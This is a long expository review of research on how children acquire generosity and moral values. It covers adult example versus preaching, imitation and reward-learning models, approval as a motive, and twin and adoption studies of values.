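Several laboratories found that generous adults made children more generous, so the effect of example doesn't depend on any one of these experiments. But when 54 kindergartners and 54 sixth graders won money in a similar game, neither an adult's example nor her urging reliably affected their donations. There is therefore fairly good evidence that an adult's example can influence giving, but only weak evidence that words can't.

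### Words that change what children give

Some kinds of talk influence children more than others. In the first two studies of *Content of preachings and power of the model/preacher*, by Eisenberg and Geisheker, 278 third and fourth graders heard an adult talk about how the recipients of donations would feel, say that people ought to share, or say something neutral. Talk about feelings increased anonymous giving, whether it came from the children's own principal or from an adult with no obvious power over them. This fits Hoffman's view of discipline, though here nobody had done anything wrong.

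Children may also have ignored the sermons in the bowling game because the sermons told them nothing new. Most children already know that adults approve of giving, but a child who has never played this game doesn't know what people do with the tokens. That would explain why Marnie Rice and Joan Grusec (1975) found that an adult who only said what she was going to give could influence children much as one who gave it. Unlike "it is good to give," the statement "I'm going to give half" tells a child what a player intends to do with the tokens.

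Ordering children to give has a more immediate effect. *The Elicitation and Durability of Altruistic Behavior in Children* (White, 1967) compared children who only watched an adult donate with others who also practised donating, either by choice or because the experimenter made them. When the stakes were reasonably high, watching alone did not make children give more in private. In White's 1972 report, children who had been made to give were more generous at first, but the effect weakened over the following days, and they were also more inclined to steal certificates.

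Some evidence suggests that preaching takes time to work. Grusec and two colleagues (1978) found that exhortation did little at first compared with an adult's example, but some effects appeared when they tested the children again weeks later. Perhaps a child who faces a different request finds a general principle more useful than a memory of one donation. However, the researchers tested several kinds of generosity, so a late effect on one of them could have been due to chance.

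### Parents in Boston and rural India

In the early experiments the adult was usually a stranger. *Give as I give* (Blake, Corbit and colleagues, 2016) used parents instead, and tested children aged three to eight, 163 in Boston and 154 in villages in south-east India. The researchers secretly asked some parents to give away nine of ten sweets, and others to give away only one, while the child watched. A third group of parents chose behind a screen. The children then divided ten sweets of their own, also behind a screen. The percentages below show how often children copied a stingy parent exactly and how often they gave more than half.

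| | Boston | Indian villages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gave exactly one sweet after a stingy parent | 25 | 43 |
| Gave exactly one sweet when the parent's choice was hidden | 2 | 0 |
| Gave more than half after a generous parent | 7 | 43 |
| Gave more than half when the parent's choice was hidden | 8 | 7 |

Stingy parents made children stingier in both places, but generous parents made children more generous only in India, and only from about the age of five. The two groups gave similar amounts when they couldn't see their parents' choice, so the Indian children weren't simply more generous.

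Blake and his colleagues suggest that Indian children may have copied more because their parents value obedience, or because they see giving as more of a duty. American children seem to treat an equal split as the most anyone need give. The researchers also point out that the Boston children start school about three years earlier, and may learn there to split things equally. Comparing only two places can't show which explanation is right. *Early prosocial development across cultures* (Callaghan and Corbit, 2017) reports that parents in different cultures encourage helping in quite different ways, yet toddlers start helping at similar ages. Parents may have more influence on whether children give something up than on whether they help someone, for example by picking up a dropped peg.

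The Boston result may seem to conflict with Rushton's because the recipients differed. Rushton's recipient was a child in poverty, while Blake's was just another child. Donation experiments usually present someone in clear need, while the simplest sharing games mention no need (Ongley, Nola and Malti, 2014). Giving nine of ten sweets to a child who may have plenty could look more like a mistake than a good example.

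Blake has since found that both words and examples can lead American children to give half. In the John Templeton Foundation's *Fair or Frugal*, he says that children will give half if they see an adult do so, if they hear that the other child needs it, or if someone merely mentions fairness. If they see an adult give away 90 per cent, they still give half. Neither copying nor obedience alone explains this, because children who only copied would give 90 per cent and children who only obeyed would need more than a mention of fairness. They seem already to have a standard that adults can remind them of but can't easily raise. However, Blake and his colleagues cite two early experiments in which American children gave more than half, one where the adult repeatedly said they should and one where they saw an experimenter praise the adult for doing so.

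### Talk and example at home

A ten-minute session with an experimenter may not show much about how years with a parent affect a child. A John Templeton Foundation review of research on generosity (2018) cites studies that link parents' example and their conversations about giving to their children's greater generosity in adulthood. But generous parents might also pass on genes that make their children generous, or raise them among generous neighbours.

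Economists have tried to address this problem using an American survey that follows the same families over time. They examined whether a child's giving changed when parents started or stopped talking to that child about it, and compared these changes between siblings. Genes and neighbourhoods that stay the same can't explain a change. Under the assumption the economists found most reasonable, talking about giving raised the chance that a child gave by at least 13 percentage points. The estimate depends on that assumption because parents may bring up charity after noticing that a child has become more or less generous. Still, it suggests that words have a larger effect than the bowling game would indicate. Parents who talk about charity may also give the child some money and tell her where to send it, which the adults who preached giving in the laboratory did not do.

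*Learned Generosity?* sets out an economic model in which a child dislikes departing far from the norm her parents set, so parents have a reason to act generously in front of her. An experiment with 147 preschoolers and their parents partly supported the model. When parents and children chose separately, their choices were unrelated. Children who had not already split equally moved closer to an adult's choice after seeing it, and fathers gave more when they knew their child would see. Parents evidently believe that their example influences children, but the lack of any relation between the separate choices suggests that this example had not made these children resemble their parents by the age of five.

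### Why an act might persuade

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2009 that learners evolved to distrust claims that are easy to fake. Once people could talk, they could gain by persuading others of things they didn't believe. Someone who wants all the mushrooms can say that they are poisonous, but if he eats them, he probably doesn't believe it. Henrich therefore suggests that learners give extra weight to acts that would seem harmful or burdensome to someone who didn't hold the belief. He calls these acts credibility-enhancing displays, and he cites the experiments on preaching and practice as evidence that children respond to them.

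Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of adults who value giving recommend it and 60 per cent would donate in the game, while among adults who don't value giving, 60 per cent recommend it and only 10 per cent would donate. If a girl starts out thinking that an adult is equally likely to belong to either group, hearing him recommend giving should make her 60 per cent confident that he values it. Seeing him donate instead should make her 86 per cent confident. If he recommends giving and then keeps everything, the odds that he values it become 0.9/0.6 × 0.4/0.9, or 2 to 3, so her confidence should fall to 40 per cent, below the 50 per cent she started with.

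Midlarsky, Bryan and Brickman (1973) found that when an adult who had behaved selfishly praised children for donating, the children gave less. The effect of the praise depended on how children interpreted it, and they apparently considered who was giving it. *Preaching and Practicing* (Rosenhan, Frederick and Burrowes, 1967) likewise found that children kept most closely to a strict standard for rewarding themselves when the adult had both taught it and followed it.

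Outside the laboratory, Jonathan Lanman and Michael Buhrmester (2017) found that American adults who remembered their parents acting on their religion were more likely to believe in God, even after accounting for how much their parents had stressed religion in other ways. But people who still believe may remember their parents' devotion better than people who don't.

Henrich's proposal has trouble explaining selfish examples. A parent gives up nothing by keeping nine sweets, so this should be poor evidence of sincere belief, yet in Boston it was the only example that influenced children. A child who would like to keep her sweets may only need to see that it is allowed. Henrich also expects children to be wary of hypocrites, but Bryan did not find that inconsistency mattered. With only 15 children in each group, he could have missed an effect.

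### One gift to a stranger

The donations in these experiments also depend on things that have little to do with values. Blake and Rand (2010) found that 288 children gave away more of their least favourite stickers than of their favourites. House, Henrich and colleagues (2012) concluded that anonymity affects children's generosity, most of all at the youngest ages. Children may also give away tokens they have just won more readily than a toy they have owned for a year.

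Rushton's second test is better evidence of a lasting influence than any donation made right after the adult leaves. But the children might have remembered what people do with tokens without caring more about the poor. Children in other experiments similarly remembered for months how to attack an inflatable doll.

Donations also measure only what children choose, not what they approve of. If preaching changed how the children in Bryan and Walbek's study talked about generosity and judged other people, it may have influenced their values without increasing their donations. The children who praised giving but kept their winnings may have been repeating what adults like to hear, or they may have meant it and felt a little ashamed.

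## Whether imitation and norm learning are forms of reinforcement learning

People who think children learn values through reward can explain copying even when the child got no reward for watching. A girl who shares after seeing her cousin share may do so because she has been rewarded for copying before. Seeing her cousin get a smile may have affected her as if the smile were for her. She may also enjoy being like her cousin, or expect him to approve. These explanations make different predictions, and experimenters have tested some of them.

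### Copying as a habit

Neal Miller and John Dollard thought children learn to copy the same way they learn any other rewarded act. In their experiments, they taught children to follow a leader to a box with a reward in it. They also gave the example of a small boy who happens to run behind his older brother when their father comes home, and both boys get a sweet. The younger boy is then more likely to run the next time his brother does. If copying is rewarded often enough, with different people and in different places, a child should begin to copy in general, including acts she has never been rewarded for.

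Donald Baer and James Sherman (1964) used a talking puppet to test whether imitation depends on reinforcement. The puppet nodded, opened and closed its mouth and said odd things, and it praised young children when they copied these actions. It also pressed a bar, but never praised anyone for copying that. Several children began pressing a bar of their own anyway, which psychologists call generalised imitation. They pressed less when the praise for copying the other actions stopped, and more when it resumed.

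Baer, Robert Peterson and Sherman (1967) then worked with three children with severe learning disabilities who didn't imitate at all. The researchers gave them food for matching what an adult did, and at first guided the children's arms. Eventually the children copied new actions as soon as they saw them. They also kept copying some actions that never earned food, as long as copying other actions did. They largely stopped copying when the food no longer depended on it.

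These experiments are good evidence that reward can produce a general tendency to copy. But the children may have taken each demonstration as a request to copy it. Peterson and Grover Whitehurst (1971) found that preschoolers kept copying when the experimenter changed or withheld the rewards, but copied much less if he left the room after showing them the action.

Baer and his colleagues thought that matching someone had itself become rewarding because it had so often come before praise or food. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes an experiment that suggests how to test such a claim. Rats first learned that a visual signal came before sugar water. The researchers then made the sugar unattractive by pairing it with a drug that made the rats sick. The rats still pressed a lever to see the signal, so they seemed to want it for itself. Similarly, if a child has come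 to enjoy matching people, she should keep copying for a while even if she has lost interest in the treats that copying used to earn. She would probably stop eventually, because signals of this kind usually lose their appeal when nothing follows them.

A child must be able to match what she sees with what she does before anyone can reward her for copying. Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, argues that children learn this too. A baby can compare her hand with someone else's, but she can't see her own face. Heyes thinks babies learn to match faces largely because adults copy them, so that a baby often smiles and sees a smile at the same moment. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) tested 106 babies four times in their first nine weeks and found no reliable copying of any gesture, though Andrew Meltzoff and others dispute the study's methods. Caroline Catmur, Vincent Walsh and Heyes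 (2007) trained adults to move their little finger when they saw an index finger move, and the reverse. Afterwards, seeing one of these fingers move tended to activate the muscle of the other, so experience can alter even this basic kind of matching.

Heyes argues that children learn how to copy, and that this learning requires only that seeing an action and doing it happen together. If she is right, reward may have little to do with how children learn to copy, though it could still affect whom they copy and when.

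### Seeing someone else rewarded

Bandura used the term "vicarious reinforcement" for the effect of seeing another person rewarded. Taken literally, the term means that giving one child sweets for an act strengthens the same response in a child who is watching. A simpler interpretation, which Bandura also came to favour, is that the watching child learns what the act leads to.

Rigoli makes the same point by separating what a person believes an action will lead to from how much she wants the result. When a child who already likes sweets sees someone get them for hitting a doll, she learns only a way to get them. If so, seeing the reward should not make a child who dislikes sweets more likely to copy. Another person's reward also can't explain all copying, because in Bandura's 1965 experiment children copied an attacker who got nothing about as much as one who got sweets.

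Watching other people may even make a child want something she had been indifferent to. Douglas Greer and Jessica Singer-Dudek (2008) tested this with six children aged three to five. At first, getting a small plastic disc (or, for one child, a piece of string) for each correct answer didn't make them do any better. Each child then worked beside another child who kept receiving discs, but got none herself however well she did. A screen hid the other child's work. This went on until she repeatedly asked for the discs or tried to take them. After that, the children worked harder and learned new tasks when discs were the reward.

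Rigoli considers this and similar studies the most compelling evidence that people can adopt each other's goals by watching, which he calls imitative incentive learning. The discs had never led to food or money, so the children probably didn't want them as a means to something else. But the children had also watched someone else get what they were refused, and small children often want a toy mainly because another child has it. They may have wanted the discs because they already disliked being left out. That six children wanted plastic discs is also weak evidence that a child can come to care about fairness because her parents do.

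### Treating a choice as a reward

In *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020) compared mathematical models of imitation. In one, value shaping, seeing someone choose an option raises the learner's own estimate of its value, as if the learner had just been rewarded for choosing it. In another, decision biasing, seeing the choice only makes the learner more likely to pick that option on the next turn.

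Suppose the girl can open a red box or a blue one, and expects nothing from either, so V is 0 for both. She sees her cousin open the red box three times but can't see what he finds. Under value shaping, each of his choices changes her estimate as follows:

V(red) ← V(red) + α(1 − V(red))

With α at 0.2, V(red) rises to 0.2, 0.36 and then 0.488, exactly as if she had opened the box herself and found a prize each time. To turn these estimates into a choice, the model uses a rule such as

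P(red) = 1 / (1 + e^(−3(V(red) − V(blue))))

The number 3 sets how strongly her estimates affect what she does. She now has an 81 per cent chance of opening the red box. If she opens it and finds nothing, V(red) falls to 0.39, but she still has a 76 per cent chance of choosing it again.

Under decision biasing, both estimates stay at 0. Her chance of choosing red starts at 50 per cent, and her cousin's latest choice raises it a fifth of the way towards 100, to 60 per cent. It returns to 50 after her turn. In another version, his three choices add up and raise her chance to 74 per cent, but the bias still disappears afterwards. The two models' predictions therefore differ most for her later choices, when her cousin is no longer showing her anything.

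Najar and colleagues had adults choose repeatedly between two symbols, one of which won points more often. Sometimes participants saw which symbol another player had picked, but not whether it had won. They thought this player was a fellow participant, but a computer made the choices. It picked the better symbol 80 per cent of the time when simulating a skilled player and 20 per cent when simulating an unskilled one.

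Value shaping best described how people responded to the skilled player. A demonstration still influenced the second choice people made after it, which decision biasing couldn't reproduce. With the unskilled player, a model that ignored the demonstrations fit best. The first two experiments had only 24 and 44 participants, but value shaping was also the best fit to data from another 302 people. In all three datasets, people gave more weight to their own wins and losses than to the other player's choices.

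Participants could tell who was skilled even though they never saw the other player win. Najar and colleagues suggest that people trust a player more each time he picks what they would have picked. Adding this to the model improved its fit to the first two experiments. The same process would make a child more willing to learn from people who already agree with her.

The paper's title calls the other player's actions a "pseudo-reward", but the experiments can't show that people found them rewarding. Najar and colleagues acknowledge that in a one-step task, adding a bonus to the reward, directly raising the estimate of a symbol's value and making the choice more likely all have the same effect. Rigoli adds that participants may have concluded that the symbol the other player chose won more points, which would have been sensible because they knew each symbol was worth the same to both players.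 The equation may therefore describe how people changed their beliefs about which symbol won more points, even though it has the form of reward learning.

### Whether agreement is pleasant

To separate copying from pleasure, Mauter and Liljeholm (2026) analysed data from 359 adults who played an online game in groups of three, in *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*. In each round, everyone chose one of two shapes, then saw what both shapes had paid and what the others had picked. Because players saw both payouts, the others' choices gave them no useful information about the money. The background behind both shapes also changed colour, depending on whether the player had won and how many of the others had made the same choice.

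If agreeing with people is rewarding in the way money is, the colours paired with agreement should have become more attractive, as a trainer's sound does to a dog that always gets a treat after it. If people just tend to copy, there is no reason for the colours to become more attractive.

In the first study, people were more likely to stay with a losing shape if both of the others had chosen it than if neither had. They came to find colours paired with winning money slightly more pleasant, but not colours paired with agreement. A model with a separate tendency to copy fitted their choices better than one in which agreement added to the reward.

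This is a good way to test the claim because it measures the reward separately from the copying that the reward is supposed to explain. However, even money had only a small effect on how people responded to the colours, and it had no consistent effect on how pleasant the colours seemed to people playing for charity. So a weak pleasure in agreeing could easily have gone unnoticed. The players were also anonymous strangers, and a child may feel quite differently about agreeing with her older cousin. Mauter and Liljeholm hadn't registered their analysis in advance.

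Evidence from brain scans is also inconclusive. Vasily Klucharev and colleagues (2009) found that when people disagreed with a group about how attractive a face was, their brain activity resembled a reward prediction error. But Mauter and Liljeholm point out that one of the areas involved, the ventral striatum, also responds to new and unpleasant things. They cite a later study that found no brain signal common to agreeing with others and receiving ordinary rewards.

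Matching someone's action could also be rewarding whether or not the learner likes that person. Triesch (2013), in *Imitation learning based on an intrinsic motivation mechanism for efficient coding*, proposes that a learner who watches a tutor builds a model of what the tutor's action looks or sounds like. When she then acts herself, her brain produces a larger reward the better the model captures the result, so closer matches are more rewarding. This predicts that she will practise alone, and that she will learn sounds more easily than facial expressions, because she can hear herself but can't see her face.

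Something similar seems to happen in songbirds, which learn their song from an adult. Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues (2016) played sounds that distorted parts of zebra finches' songs while the birds were singing. Dopamine neurons became less active after a distorted note, and more active when a note that was often distorted was left undistorted. The birds got no food or company for singing well, so their brains apparently produced the signal themselves.

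Babies copy selectively, though. György Gergely and colleagues (2002) showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. A week later, 69 per cent of the babies used their foreheads if her hands had been free, but only 21 per cent did if she had been holding a blanket around herself. A reward for matching her movement should have had much the same effect in both cases. Gergely thinks the babies saw that she had a reason not to use her hands when she was holding the blanket. Markus Paulus and colleagues (2011) suggest more simply that babies need their hands on the table to lean forward, so they found it easier to copy her when her hands were there too.

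### Working out what someone wants

In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner infers what someone values from what he does. Suppose the girl's cousin walks past a bowl of grapes and climbs on a chair to reach a biscuit. He might do this 80 per cent of the time if he strongly preferred biscuits, but only 10 per cent of the time if he liked both foods equally. If the girl thought these two possibilities equally likely beforehand, she should now be about 89 per cent sure that he strongly prefers biscuits, because 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) is 0.89.

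The name is confusing because nobody is reinforcing the girl. She assumes that her cousin wants something he finds rewarding, and she learns what it is by inference. That inference doesn't determine what she does next. She could fetch him a biscuit, hide the biscuits, or decide that biscuits must be better than she thought.

Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik (1997) reported that toddlers can recognise a preference without sharing it. An adult showed that she liked broccoli and disliked crackers, then held out her hand for some food. Most 18-month-olds gave her broccoli, although they preferred crackers themselves, while 14-month-olds usually gave her crackers. Later experiments by Ted Ruffman and colleagues suggest that children learn to do this at a later age, but they clearly do learn it. A child can learn what other people value, or what their rules are, without coming to share those values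 or wanting to follow those rules.

Najar and colleagues also tested a model in which people inferred the other player's preferences and kept them separate from their own estimates of each symbol's value. This model did worse than value shaping. But participants could check each symbol's reward for themselves, and nobody asked them to think about the other player's preferences. Najar and colleagues accept that people may infer goals when they have only demonstrations to learn from, which is often a child's position when she first encounters a custom.

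### Praise as a message

A child can also learn what someone wants from praise and punishment. Suppose a father gives his daughter a raisin each time she puts a toy in the box, and mildly scolds her when she takes one out. If a raisin is worth 1 to her and the scolding −0.5, she gains 0.5 each time she takes a toy out and puts it back. A child who cared only about the total would keep doing this. The father expects her to realise instead that he wants a tidy floor.

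In 2019, Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, looked for loops of this kind in how adults teach. Participants had to train 24 cartoon dogs to follow a path to a house without walking on the flowerbeds. They saw each dog take one step on a grid of nine squares, then chose a response on a scale from an electric shock, through scolding and praise, to a few treats. The researchers also asked whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures, such as two scoldings and three lots of praise, to nothing. They could then count the loops that participants thought a dog would enjoy.

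Of the 39 participants who taught a dog the route into a house, 36 gave rewards that created at least one loop, in which the dog could keep collecting reward by walking back and forth or in circles. A dog that wanted as much reward as possible would have learned to do this and might never have entered the house, but one that took praise to mean "yes, that way" could have learned the route. Another 80 people gave similar feedback, whether they could respond only with words or only with things like taps, rubs and biscuits.

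Ho and colleagues still found a strong bias towards using rewards as messages in later experiments, where people trained a single learner over time. Some of these learners were computer programs that did exploit rewards, so a failure to notice the loops probably doesn't explain the bias. The messages weren't always clear, since 16 of the 39 participants in the first experiment tended to reward any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction.

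The learners in these experiments were cartoons, so the results show how adults expect teaching to work, not how children learn. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (2021), Sarin, Ho and colleagues similarly found that people expected a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveyed the same message. This fits the finding that late punishment can be effective when it comes with a reason, since a child who knows what a scolding is about doesn't need to hear it as she reaches for the toy.

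### Wanting approval

A child who has been told what her father wants still needs a reason to do it. In *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action*, FeldmanHall, Son and Heffner (2018) take the more traditional view that reward and punishment lead people to learn moral norms and keep to them, because people expect others to repay good with good and bad with bad. They also review evidence that following norms activates brain regions that process reward.

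In 2025 Steven Byrnes proposed a more specific motive, an innate "approval reward" in the brain that makes it pleasant when someone we like or admire feels good about us, and unpleasant when that person feels bad about us. In his account, the reward also spreads to imagined approval. Byrnes suggests that most people picture how they look to others thousands of times a day and get a faint reward each time. A girl who shares when no one is watching might be enjoying the thought of her grandmother's approval. He doesn't claim to have found the brain cells responsible.

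Byrnes also says that humans imitate because they want to, unlike language models imitating human text. Imitation can show a child how to get something she already wants, as when she wants an apple and sees her brother take one from a cupboard. It can also give her a new want, as when she admires older children on skateboards and starts to want a skateboard. Byrnes traces this new want to innate social reward.

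People sometimes copy others when they would rather not. Marcel Brass and colleagues found that people are slower to lift one finger while watching a hand lift a different one, even though the hand has nothing to do with their task. Children also learn many things without deciding to, such as which speech sounds matter in their parents' language. Byrnes could reply that these are reflexes and beliefs, while his claim is about choices. He points out that no society has people who are kind only because cruelty has never occurred to them. That defence is reasonable, but it limits his claim to why children perform an act and leaves out how they learned it.

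Approval also doesn't easily explain why people enforce norms. A girl whose friends admire honesty can win their approval by being honest, but scolding a liar will win it only if they take the scolding as a sign that she values honesty. They would be unlikely to take it that way unless people already tended to scold those whose behaviour they disliked. So something other than approval must have started the practice, though approval might keep it going.

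Byrnes has replied with a two-stage explanation. Suppose two sisters disagree about what the family should eat. They get angry because each makes the other's evening worse, and no norm is involved. Everyone learns from such scenes that people get angry about things they care about. A girl can then show her friends that she shares their values by getting angry at the same things. The second stage has some support in adults, since FeldmanHall and colleagues cite evidence that people trust those who punish unfairness.

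The desire for approval is a less convincing explanation when three-year-olds tell a puppet that it is playing a game wrongly, because they would have to be trying to impress the experimenter with their loyalty to a game they had just learned. They may instead be copying how adults correct them.

Jordan Theriault, Liane Young and Lisa Feldman Barrett (2021) explain the feeling of obligation without appealing to expected praise or payment. On their account, the brain constantly predicts what will happen next and uses energy to deal with surprises, many of which come from other people. A girl can predict how her family will behave if she does what they expect, but not if she does something odd. She therefore feels uneasy about letting them down, and she experiences this unease as a sense that she should do what they expect.

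This account predicts that people will feel some obligation even towards someone whose approval they don't want. It could also explain why harmless conventions feel binding. It fits less well with a child who defies everyone she knows because she thinks they are being unfair, though she may be living up to what she has come to expect of herself. And someone who believes in internal reward can always say that avoiding surprise is the reward.

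### What would count against a reward explanation

That last reply is too easy, because one can describe any behaviour as the pursuit of some reward. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) showed that this is a serious problem for anyone trying to infer what people want from what they do. A girl who tidies her room may want it tidy and be good at getting what she wants. She may want it messy and always do the opposite of what would achieve that. Or she may have no goal and just tidy. All three descriptions fit everything she does. Choosing the simplest description does not reliably solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that absurd descriptions can be about as simple as sensible ones. To choose between them, an observer has to assume something about how people pursue their goals.

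Chomsky's complaint about "reinforcement" also applies to the claim that copying is rewarding. That claim is empty unless we specify where the reward comes from, because different sources lead to different predictions.

| Why the child copies | If nobody will ever know | If copying stops earning anything | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying has paid off before | She copies at first | Copying fades | Rewarding her for doing the opposite of what she sees reduces copying in general |
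| She saw someone get a reward | She copies if she can still get the reward | Copying fades | She copies only if she wants that reward |
| Matching is innately pleasant | She copies | She goes on copying | Sights and sounds that accompany a match become attractive |
| She wants approval | She copies less | She goes on while people approve | She copies people she admires more than people she dislikes |
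| She thinks this is how to do it | She copies | She goes on copying | She stops if she learns that the person made a mistake |

Copying when nobody is watching is the best-known of these tests, but it is hard to arrange. In Bandura's first experiment with the inflatable clown, which Rigoli cites as a case of children copying in a non-social setting, the experimenter sat in the room doing paperwork because some children wouldn't have stayed there alone. Bandura's 1965 experiment is better evidence, since the children were alone and still copied a good deal. The visitors to Edinburgh Zoo who copied a stranger's useless actions also had little reason to want his approval.

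None of this rules out approval reward, because a child can imagine approval when she is alone. Byrnes would have to say how much weaker imagined approval is. Researchers could measure this separately by testing how hard a child will work at a dull task for a smile from each of several adults, and how hard she works when they won't find out. If approval explains her copying, the same differences should appear in whom she copies and how much she copies when alone. If she copies an adult whose smile she won't work for, when the adult has left and she has nothing to gain, approval is probably not the reason.

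Experimenters could test norms in much the same way. They could teach a child a game, then let her find out that the adult she most admires dislikes children correcting each other. A child who corrects the puppet to win approval should stop when that adult is watching. If she keeps correcting it, she probably cares about the rule.

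## What twin and adoption studies say about parents, genes and values

Researchers cannot randomly assign children to families, so studies of twins and adopted children are the closest substitute for an experiment. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Adopted children grow up with parents who gave them none of their genes. If parents' rewards, examples or moral teaching shape values, children raised in the same home should be more alike than their genes alone would make them.

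### Two correlations and three shares

Suppose researchers ask several thousand pairs of twins how much they value helping people. The answers correlate 0.45 within identical pairs and 0.28 within fraternal pairs. A correlation of 1 would mean that twins always matched, and 0 that they were no more alike than strangers. Twin researchers divide the differences between people into three shares that add up to 1. Heritability (A) is the share associated with genetic differences. Shared environment (C) covers whatever else makes twins from the same family alike. Nonshared environment (E) covers whatever else makes them differ, including chance and measurement error.

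Identical twins have all of A and C in common, while fraternal twins have half of A and all of C:

r(identical) = A + C

r(fraternal) = ½A + C

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves half of A, so

A = 2(0.45 − 0.28) = 0.34

C = 0.45 − 0.34 = 0.11

E = 1 − 0.45 = 0.55

Researchers now fit statistical models to all the data at once, but the reasoning is the same.

These shares describe differences between people, so a heritability of 0.34 doesn't mean that a third of the girl's kindness came from her genes and the rest from her family. "Shared" is also misleading, because it refers to effects, not events. In *Nonshared environment* (2024), Robert Plomin, a behavioural geneticist in London, gives the example of divorce, which happens to both siblings but may affect each of them differently, in which case its effects belong to E. E also includes measurement error. If the same children's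 answers correlated 0.75 from one week to the next, 0.25 of the 0.55 would be error, leaving 0.30 for real influences.

### Which way the errors run

The arithmetic depends on several assumptions, and each one biases the result in a particular direction when it fails.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Effect on the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins' | People treat identical twins more alike in ways that affect the trait | A too high, C too low |
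| Parents don't choose partners who resemble them | Kind people marry kind people, so fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes | A too low, C too high |
| Genetic effects simply add up | Some depend on combinations of genes, which fraternal twins seldom share | A too high, C too low |
| The same home affects all children alike | Some children respond to it more because of their genes | A too high |
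| Parents' genes are unrelated to the homes they provide | Kind parents pass on both their genes and a kind home | C too high |
| Raters judge each twin separately | A parent exaggerates how much fraternal twins differ, or treats any pair as a unit | A too high in the first case, C in the second |
| The measure has no random error | Children answer carelessly | E too high, A and C too low |

Even small violations of these assumptions can change the estimates. If 0.05 of the correlation between identical twins came from people treating them alike, removing it would leave 0.40, making the genetic share (A) 0.24 and the shared-environment share (C) 0.16. If instead couples resembled each other so much that fraternal twins shared 60 per cent of the relevant genes, A would be 0.17/0.4, or about 0.43, and C would be close to zero. This second bias is a particular worry for religion and politics,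 because people often marry someone who agrees with them.

Adding parents and other relatives to a twin model can help separate the effects of genes and culture, but not always. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* explains that culture can pass from parent to child in the same pattern as genes. When it does, no model can distinguish the two without data on families separated by adoption or fostering.

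Studies of DNA avoid some of these problems. A parent has two copies of most genes and passes on one of each pair at random, so the genetic differences between siblings are random. Family-based genomic studies use this randomness to separate the effects of a child's own genes from those of her parents' genes, neighbourhood and ancestry. These studies need very large samples. In 2025, Junming Guan and colleagues published a method that also uses people whose relatives have not given DNA. Across 19 traits in a British database, it increased the effective sample size by 47 to 107 per cent compared with using siblings alone. The traits included height and schooling, but not moral values.

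Heritability estimates based on DNA have also been lower than those based on comparing twins. In *The winding roads to adulthood*, Rimfeld, Malanchini and colleagues (2021) studied 57 traits, including attitudes and life goals, in nearly 5,000 pairs of British twins aged 21 to 25. Average heritability was 34 per cent by the twin method but about 10 per cent when estimated from common DNA variants. Rare variants that the DNA method misses could explain part of the gap, and so could errors in the twin method's assumptions.

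### Kindness from two to seven

The largest study of kindness in young twins found that the family's influence faded quickly. In *Prosocial behavior from early to middle childhood*, Knafo and Plomin (2006) had parents rate 9,424 pairs at ages two, three, four and seven. At two, shared environment accounted for 47 per cent of the differences in helping, sharing and comforting, and genes for 32 per cent. By seven, shared environment accounted for 3 per cent and genes for 61 per cent.

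The high estimate of shared-environment effects (C) at age two fits Dahl's finding that encouragement and praise increased helping only in babies under 15 months. Some families may draw their children into helping earlier than others, with the late starters catching up by age seven. But parents supplied all the ratings at age two, and a mother who thinks of both her twins as kind will rate them alike, which inflates C. Two other results suggest that this bias isn't the whole explanation. Teachers' ratings at seven largely agreed with parents', and when Knafo and other colleagues watched 409 pairs of toddlers react to an adult who pretended to be hurt, genetic effects again rose with age and shared effects fell.

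The pattern may also hold outside the West. Hur and Rushton (2007), in *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour*, collected mothers' ratings of 514 pairs of South Korean twins aged two to nine. Genes accounted for 55 per cent of the differences and nonshared environment for 45 per cent. The influence of shared environment seemed to fade with age here too, but the trend could have been due to chance.

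*Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood* contrasts the high heritability of parents' ratings with the results of an experiment in which seven- to nine-year-olds could make up for another child's bad treatment. The experiment found no significant influence of genes or shared environment. The paper suggests that parents rate behaviour across many situations, while a task measures it in one. Hartshorne and May's tests of honesty correlated only about 0.23 with each other, so even twins with exactly the same general honesty would be expected to correlate only about 0.23 on a single test.

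### Values, politics and religion

Researchers have also asked twins about their values directly. In *Values in Middle Childhood*, Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015) had 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins sort 20 cartoons into five levels of importance. Each cartoon showed a child doing something, such as helping others. Genes accounted for 29 per cent of the differences in how highly the children ranked other people's welfare, 31 per cent for tradition and security, and 47 per cent for power and achievement. Nonshared environment accounted for the rest. For independence and excitement, the researchers found no genetic influence, and shared environment accounted for 19 per cent of the differences.

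These figures are much less certain than they look, because the sample had only 62 identical and 112 fraternal pairs. With a sample that size and the correlations in the worked example, the simple formula gives a heritability of 0.34, plus or minus about 0.52. Fitted models can give narrower margins, mostly by assuming that some of the shares are zero. The study could easily have missed a modest influence of the home. The children also had to rank the cartoons, so the study couldn't distinguish a child who cared deeply about everything from one who cared about nothing.

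Larger studies point the same way, though. Knafo and Spinath, in *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, studied 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. Uzefovsky and colleagues report that heritability in that study was between 28 and 55 per cent and that the remaining differences were due to nonshared environment. Christian Kandler and colleagues (2016) studied 399 pairs of the same age along with their parents and concluded that children's values resembled their parents' mainly because of shared genes. In *Beyond culture and the family*, Louise Twito and Ariel Knafo-Noam reviewed all the published twin studies of values and found that identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins for most values in most studies.

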